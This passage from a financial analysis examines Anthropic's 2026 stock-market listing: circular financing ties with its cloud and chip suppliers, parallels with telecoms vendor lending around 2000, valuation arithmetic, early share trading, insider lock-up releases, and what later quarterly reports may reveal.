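Investors were already worried. CoreWeave's shares fell by 47.5 percent in the month to 6 November, compared with 22 percent at Broadcom and 21.4 percent at Nvidia, while Amazon's hardly moved. Duprey links the falls to Anthropic's commitments, but most of that month came before the amendment of 2 November, and the companies had other problems. Alphabet's shares fell almost as much as Oracle's despite Alphabet's much stronger finances, so debt alone does not explain the pattern.

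Nvidia would also share the losses, because it has guaranteed up to $108.5 billion of obligations owed by AI cloud and data-centre companies. In August its finance chief, Colette Kress, said labs needed such help because they were growing "faster than what their balance sheets and credit profiles can support". In a downturn, several partners could need payment at the same time, while Nvidia's chip sales were falling.

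### The Bank of England's warning

The Bank of England has been concerned mainly with lenders. Green quoted its phrase "circular arrangements" to support his case against Anthropic's listing, but the Bank's December 2025 Financial Stability Report made a broader argument about debt. It cited industry estimates that AI infrastructure could cost more than $5 trillion over five years. Companies were expected to raise about half of that externally, mostly by borrowing.

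The Bank warned that a fall in AI share prices could cause losses on loans, because AI companies had closer ties to credit markets and to one another. For example, a neocloud might plan to repay a loan by selling shares. If investors no longer wanted them, the lender could lose money even though the neocloud's computers worked and some customers still paid.

This supports Green's concern about borrowing more strongly than it supports his claims about revenue. A bank can lose money on a data centre loan even if the data centre's only customer is independent of its suppliers. Circular financing increases the danger when one company is an investor, a supplier and a guarantor, because losses in all three roles could force it to stop supporting its customers.

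### How close is the telecoms comparison?

Around 2000, makers of telephone and internet equipment lent money to new carriers that could not easily borrow elsewhere. The American manufacturer Lucent had promised customers about $8.1 billion in loans and guarantees by autumn 2000, roughly a quarter of its annual sales. Customers had drawn only part of that. The following year, Lucent set aside more than $2 billion for bad debts and customer loans. Its Canadian competitor Nortel also promised billions of dollars and had to write down much of what it had lent.

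Lucent's loans to Winstar, a wireless carrier, show how such lending can distort sales. Lucent agreed in 1998 to lend Winstar up to $2 billion, largely to buy Lucent's equipment. Winstar went bankrupt in April 2001 and Lucent lost about $700 million. A US bankruptcy court later found that Lucent had pressed Winstar to buy equipment it did not yet need, so that Lucent could report the sales.

Network-capacity swaps were a different practice. Suppose two carriers each sell the other $100 million of capacity on their networks. The payments cancel out, but each carrier records $100 million of revenue. If each treats its purchase as an asset that lasts twenty years, it records a cost of only $5 million in the first year and appears to have earned $95 million. The US carrier Qwest used swaps of this kind. In 2004 it paid a $250 million penalty to settle the securities regulator's charges that it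 had improperly recorded more than $3.8 billion of revenue from swaps and other deals.

Anthropic's arrangements resemble loans from a supplier to its customer more than capacity swaps. A lender can lose money when its customer fails, whereas two companies that swap capacity can raise their reported sales with almost no cash or outside demand. Amazon buys Claude and sells Anthropic compute, but these are different products, and each company has uses for what it buys. Broadcom's notes are the closest match to Lucent's lending, because Broadcom would finance the use of its own equipment. The notes are capped at $42 billion, which is more than a third of Broadcom's projected AI chip revenue for fiscal 2027. Lucent's lending commitments were a smaller share of its sales. But Anthropic can draw the notes only gradually, as its rent falls due.

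| | Telecoms around 2000 | Anthropic and its suppliers in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Credit for customers | Loans and guarantees from equipment makers | Investments, notes and guarantees |
| Long commitments | Carriers built networks years ahead of demand | Contracts run as late as 2045 |
| Suppliers' finances | Lucent had little spare cash | The largest clouds are very profitable but spend more than their operations bring in |
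| Use of capacity | Most new long-distance fibre was unused | Anthropic pays extra for short-term compute |
| Customers' sales | Many new carriers had small sales and large debts | Revenue grew 47 percent in one quarter |

The strongest differences are in the last two rows. A carrier with empty cables could not easily turn them into sales, while Anthropic has customers for Claude and says it needs more compute. But telephone companies also pointed to rapidly growing internet traffic. Much of the capacity in Anthropic's contracts does not exist yet, and today's shortage is poor evidence that the company will need all the capacity due in 2030.

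The suppliers' greater wealth offers only limited protection, because not all of them share it. Amazon earned $79.5 billion from its operations in nine months and could survive losses that would have ruined Lucent, but Anthropic also has contracts with companies like Nscale, which could not.

A glut of AI chips might also leave behind less of value than a glut of fibre. Unused fibre could still carry traffic years later, once demand caught up. AI chips lose value as faster ones appear, so a lender that repossessed them from a failed neocloud would have to find a new customer quickly.

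## What did the listing test, and what was the result?

CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO set for blastoff this week* (2026) presented the listing as a key test for the AI boom. The listing tested how much Anthropic would disclose and what outside investors would pay after reading the disclosures. Anthropic published many of the main terms of its deals, and investors paid 41 percent more per share than in the private round in May. It will take years to find out whether Anthropic can earn enough to pay for the compute it has ordered.

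### What the prospectus made public

Some of the facts were public before Anthropic filed anything. Cape Fear Advisors had found Amazon's convertible notes and staged credit facility in Amazon's own quarterly report. The facility expires thirty months after the listing, in May 2029. The public was also not quite as late to buy as Green suggested, because a few ordinary investors already owned part of Anthropic through listed funds. One such fund had about 18 percent of its assets in the company.

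The prospectus added prices and conditions, such as the 9 percent interest on Broadcom's notes and the revenue targets attached to Google's money. It also gave a figure for Anthropic's compute on short leases, which was $5.0 billion in the third quarter alone. Evan Schlossman, a fund manager whose fund owns part of OpenAI, had asked about these leases in August in *Anthropic needs to bring in Amazon-style earnings* (Gerut, 2026), because they expose a lab to sudden price rises.

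EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Names Seven Buyers for Conditional $26 Billion Placement* (2026) reports that, according to the 10 November amendment, sales through cloud platforms made up about 44 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, down from 48 percent in the same months of 2025. A larger share of revenue therefore came from customers who bought directly from Anthropic.

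Anthropic still withheld the milestones, revenue targets and some conversion prices in its financing agreements with suppliers, so outsiders cannot calculate how much financing it would lose if its revenue fell by a fifth.

### Eighteen relationships, four named by both sides

A prospectus gives one company's account of its deals. Cape Fear Advisors compared Anthropic's amended prospectus with everything its partners had filed with the US securities regulator in 2026, and found eighteen relationships, or "ties". It counted Google's shareholding and cloud contract as two separate ties.

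| Who names the other company | Ties | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 4 | Amazon, Broadcom, Nscale, SpaceX |
| Only Anthropic | 8 | Nvidia |
| Only the partner | 4 | Akamai |
| Neither | 2 | CoreWeave |

Most of the apparent secrecy in the result of four out of eighteen has an ordinary explanation. A listed company has to disclose what matters to its own shareholders, and a contract that is huge for Anthropic can be minor for its supplier. Akamai named Anthropic, whose contract is worth about 39 percent of Akamai's revenue each year, while Alphabet did not, and Google's contract is worth about 4 percent of Alphabet's revenue. Amazon is the exception, since it names Anthropic although the contract is worth only 1.5 percent of its revenue, but it also has a far larger investment to explain.

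Some companies named Anthropic in one document but not in a later one. Broadcom named it when announcing a deal in April, then wrote "our customer" in its quarterly report. SpaceX named it in its own prospectus and later called it "Customer B". Of the four companies in the first row, only Amazon named Anthropic in its latest regular report. Anyone tracing the money therefore has to match amounts and dates across many companies' filings, as the newsletter did.

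Amazon and Google together owned 28 percent of Anthropic after the offering, but Anthropic also left them out of the prospectus sections on main shareholders and conflicts of interest because their shares have no vote. Anthropic describes their contracts elsewhere in the prospectus, so someone who reads the whole document will miss little.

### Why one price range gave two valuations

The $2 trillion figure that Green attacked came from Anthropic's investors in August. On 10 November the company set a price range of $70 to $78 a share. The Straits Times' *Anthropic targets US$1 trillion IPO valuation* (2026) put the company's value at up to $1.02 trillion, while the same range implied about $1.4 trillion on a fully diluted basis.

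The lower figure counts the 13.09 billion shares that would have been outstanding under the original plan, and the higher one uses the fully diluted count of roughly 18.1 billion:

$78 × 13.09 billion ≈ $1.02 trillion

$78 × 18.1 billion ≈ $1.41 trillion

After Anthropic enlarged the offer, there were 13.2 billion existing shares, or 18.1 billion including those due to be issued. Amazon's unconverted notes account for nearly a third of the difference, and most of the rest is pay and donations that Anthropic owes in shares. The smaller count should be used to calculate the market value of existing shares, but the larger one is better for judging whether the price is reasonable, because everyone who is due shares will eventually divide the profits with today's owners.

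Cape Fear Advisors noted that the choice of share count changed the valuation by 37 percent, while the final price was only 12 percent above the middle of the price range. Much of the apparent disagreement about Anthropic's value that month was therefore about how many shares to count.

### How the shares traded

Anthropic and a few existing shareholders sold 980 million shares at $83, which raised about $81 billion before the banks took up their option. The Business Times' *Anthropic valued at US$1.5 trillion as IPO raises record US$81 billion* (2026) called the price a sign of strong demand. SpaceX had set the previous record in June.

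The shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November and closed at about $97, which was 17 percent above the offering price but about 13 percent below the opening price. They closed at $88.30 the next day, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026), AiSeek's automated summary of news reports, gives a low of $73.85 the following week and mentions a broader fall in technology shares.

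The price then recovered quickly. On 4 December it touched a record $124.17 before dropping to $114.44 within the first minutes of trading, down 5.45 percent, according to 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌 跌幅扩大至5.5%* (2026). That percentage implies a close of about $121 the day before, roughly 45 percent above the offering price.

| Price | Date | Value of outstanding shares, trillions of dollars | Fully diluted value, trillions of dollars |
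|---|---|---|---|
| $83.00 | Offering, 18 November | 1.10 | 1.51 |
| About $97 | Close, 19 November | 1.30 | 1.78 |
| $73.85 | Low, following week | 0.99 | 1.35 |
| $106.45 | Close, 30 November | 1.42 | 1.95 |
| About $121 | Close, 3 December | 1.62 | 2.21 |

The values from 19 November on include the 147 million shares that the banks bought under their option. The later fully diluted values are slightly too low, because employees' stock options count for more shares when the price rises.

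Anthropic was therefore worth more in early December than the $2 trillion its backers had talked about in August. Its fully diluted market value passed that figure once the shares rose above about $109. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026), published on 4 December, still compared the $2 trillion with the $1.5 trillion offering value as though Anthropic had fallen short, which was true only of the offering.

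### How much profit would $2 trillion require?

The research firm New Constructs gave the lowest valuation. Dina (2026), in *‘Most ridiculous IPO of 2026’*, reported in October that the firm thought Anthropic might be worth $144 billion. New Constructs calculated that to justify a $2 trillion price, Anthropic would need profits twice as large as Nvidia's by 2035. Nvidia earned $120.1 billion in its last fiscal year, so if New Constructs used that figure, Anthropic would need about $240 billion a year.

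Gerut's estimate was much lower. Companies in the Nasdaq 100, an index of large companies listed on the Nasdaq exchange, traded at an average of 34 times their past year's profit, or 25 times their next year's expected profit. At those multiples, a $2 trillion valuation corresponds to $59 billion to $79 billion of annual profit.

The two estimates are compatible because they refer to different dates. Gerut asked what Anthropic would have to earn now, or very soon, to look like an average member of the index. An investor who has to wait nine years for the profit needs more of it. Suppose that investor wants a return of 10 percent a year and expects the shares to trade at 20 times profit in 2035. These assumptions are only an illustration:

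$2 trillion × 1.10⁹ ≈ $4.7 trillion

$4.7 trillion ÷ 20 ≈ $236 billion of annual profit

The revenue Anthropic would need depends on its profit margin. Nvidia keeps about 56 cents of each dollar of revenue as profit, and Apple about 27 cents. To earn $240 billion, Anthropic would need revenue of about $430 billion with Nvidia's margin or $890 billion with Apple's. To reach those levels from the third-quarter rate of $67.8 billion a year, revenue would have to grow 23 to 33 percent every year for nine years.

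Companies this size have grown at the lower end of that range before. Amazon's revenue grew by about 25 percent a year between 2012 and 2021, from $61 billion to $470 billion, but its profit in 2021 was only about $33 billion. Anthropic would have to match that growth with a much higher profit margin, even though open models and price cuts are already putting pressure on its prices.

The $144 billion valuation is harder to defend. Anthropic had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, so the estimate leaves about $12 billion for a business that had $17.0 billion of revenue in a single quarter. A value that low makes sense only if Anthropic's compute commitments are likely to use up nearly everything it earns. That could happen if growth stopped soon, but it is a pessimistic forecast for a central estimate.

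### The investors' case

Anthropic's backers pointed to its growth to justify a high valuation. One of them said in The Next Web's *Anthropic’s $2trn IPO is priced below what AI stocks already fetch* that a company growing 800 percent a year should trade at 30 times revenue "at the incredibly low end", which would make Anthropic worth $3 trillion. That figure assumes $100 billion of revenue, and investors expected annualised revenue to reach $100 billion to $120 billion by the end of 2026.

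The accounts later supported the claim about past growth. Revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was thirteen times as high as in the same months of 2025. But growth was slowing by the time Anthropic listed. Revenue rose 47 percent in the third quarter, which would compound to about 370 percent over a year, less than half the investor's figure.

Another quarter of 47 percent growth would bring quarterly revenue to about $25 billion, or $100 billion annualised. The early December market value of $2.2 trillion would be 22 times that annualised figure. Mowshowitz expected growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter, but the annual results are not out yet.

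The backers also pointed out that Palantir and Nebius traded at about 55 times revenue. This comparison is weak support for Anthropic's price, because those shares might be overpriced too. The backers also stood to gain from a high valuation. The Next Web reported signs of trouble as well. Claude's leading model cost more than two and a half times as much to use as OpenAI's flagship, and analysts of business payments found many American companies reaching the limit of what they would spend on AI. To grow quickly at $68 billion a year, Anthropic will need customers with larger budgets or many more customers.

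### Did the suppliers buy or sell?

No investor-supplier sold shares in the offering. NPR's *AI giant Anthropic raises more than $100 billion in record-setting IPO* (2026) identifies the sellers as Anthropic's seven founders. According to Anthropic, they sold 23.6 million shares, worth just under $2 billion at the offering price.

The seven suppliers that bought $26.0 billion of shares made fewer new decisions than the total suggests:

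| Buyer | Amount, billions of dollars | Earlier agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 10.0 | Option in its 2026 financing agreement |
| Nvidia | 10.0 | Probably its November 2025 promise to invest |
| AMD | 2.5 | Part of a commitment of up to $5.0 billion, made in July with a hardware order |
| Broadcom, Micron and Microsoft | 1.0 each | None reported for these purchases |
| TSMC | 0.5 | None reported for this purchase |

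So only $3.5 billion of the total had no reported agreement behind it. AMD's purchase is the clearest case of a supplier investing as part of a sale, because the same July agreement covered both the hardware and the shares.

The suppliers did not set the price either. Each agreed to spend a fixed dollar amount at whatever price the public offering produced, so a higher price gave them fewer shares. The offering could have gone ahead even if their purchase had fallen through. But other investors knew by 10 November that $26 billion was coming from companies that understood Anthropic's technology, and that may have reassured them, as Baker argued about the earlier investments.

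Amazon, the largest investor-supplier, neither bought nor sold shares, but it received shares when some of its notes converted. Its older holdings and Google's are largely locked up. Anthropic's agreements restricting sales cover about 15.5 billion shares, so many that they must include at least part of each company's stake. No such agreement covers the shares that the seven suppliers bought at the listing, but US rules normally prevent investors from publicly reselling privately bought shares for at least six months. For now, the fact that the suppliers haven't sold shows little about their confidence.

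### What a share price can say about circularity

The share price is most informative about the claim that suppliers had inflated Anthropic's valuation in private rounds. If they had, independent investors should have paid less once they could read the contracts. Those investors had the prospectus for more than three weeks, then paid $83 for shares that had cost $58.90 in May. By 3 December the price was more than twice the May price. This is the opposite of what the critics' argument implied, though it does not prove that either the private or the public price was fair.

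The share price is much weaker evidence of how circular the suppliers' sales are. Money that goes from Google to Anthropic and back appears as revenue at Google and as a cost at Anthropic. Someone could believe that much of Google's business with Anthropic is circular and still buy Anthropic's shares, because Google would be paying for compute that helps Anthropic win real customers. Some buyers may also have known about the contracts and disliked them, but expected to sell at a higher price within days.

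The size of the price swings is another reason for caution. The price rose 68 percent between the low in late November and the record on 4 December, adding roughly $900 billion to the fully diluted value. Anthropic published no new accounts in between. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026) connected the high on 3 December with news about cryptography. If the low price had reflected investors' judgment of circular financing, they would have to have reversed that judgment about the same contracts a week or so later.

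The offering also covered only about 8 percent of the outstanding shares, and the most enthusiastic buyers set a price for all the rest. Investors who think a share is overpriced can borrow it and sell it, but this is usually harder and more expensive when few shares are available.

A rising share price also helps sustain the arrangements that critics object to. If the shares end the year at $121, up $38 since the offering, Amazon's stake will have gained about $74 billion before tax. Fair value gains like this can make a supplier look richer and help it borrow for more data centres. A higher price also makes it cheaper for Anthropic to raise money, which it could spend on more compute. Raising $50 billion would take about 600 million new shares at $83 but only 413 million at $121. The price is therefore partly a cause of the spending it is supposed to test, and a long fall would tend to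 reduce that spending.

### Index funds and insiders' sales

Anthropic is due to join the Nasdaq 100 in the coming months, which will move its share price for reasons that have little to do with Claude. The German market report *IPO-Absturz vergessen* (2026) predicted that joining would push the shares higher. Funds that track an index have to buy whatever is in it, at any price. Other traders often buy beforehand so that they can sell to those funds, and they may have caused some of the early December rise.

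Green had complained that savers would end up owning Anthropic through index funds without choosing it. He is right that this will happen, so buying by index funds should not count as evidence that investors have confidence in the company.

The number of shares for sale will grow at the same time. Companies going public usually make insiders agree not to sell for a set period, called a lock-up, so that a flood of shares does not depress the price. Anthropic is releasing its insiders in stages. MarketWatch lists the dates, and warns that the extra supply could weigh on the price:

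| Date | Shares insiders may newly sell, millions | Total available for trading, millions |
|---|---|---|
| Offering, 19 November | Up to 315, besides the 1,127 sold in the offering | 1,442 |
| 15 December | 303 | 1,745 |
| 5 January | 303 | 2,048 |
| 19 January | 353 | 2,401 |
| 2 February | 353 | 2,754 |
| Two trading days after the annual results | About 1,700 | About 4,450 |

The four releases from December to February cover 1.3 billion shares, worth almost $160 billion at $121 a share, far more than the $93.5 billion Anthropic and its founders sold in November. Most holders probably won't sell everything they can. Employees who sell may want to buy a house or avoid having all their savings in one company, so heavy selling would not necessarily mean they had lost faith in Anthropic.

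Sales by suppliers would be more informative. The December release includes some Class N shares, the non-voting kind that suppliers hold. If Google or Amazon sold a large stake and Anthropic kept buying the same amount of compute from it, that would show the purchases did not depend on the shareholding. If Anthropic moved its business elsewhere soon after the sale, the critics would have a stronger case.

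### What the quarterly reports will show

Anthropic now has to publish quarterly accounts, which will be better evidence about circular financing than its share price. The most direct sign will be whether it draws on the money its suppliers still offer. Adding the listing proceeds to its September balance gives it about $250 billion of cash and short-term investments, so it has no obvious need for Broadcom's notes at 9 percent. If it issued large amounts of them anyway, that would suggest it already needed its own cash for other bills.

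The annual results for 2026 will also show whether any customer provided 10 percent or more of revenue, as two did in 2025. If a cloud company is one of them, Anthropic's sales depend more on its suppliers than the published figures have shown. Investors will also see for the first time whether revenue growth has recovered from the third quarter while the bill for the next twelve months, $70.7 billion at the end of September, keeps rising.

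The suppliers' reports will help to check Anthropic's. In September, Amazon and Anthropic each had to estimate what a share was worth, and their valuations of the same notes differed by $15.7 billion. Both can now start from the market price, so any large gap that remains at the end of December must come from their other assumptions.
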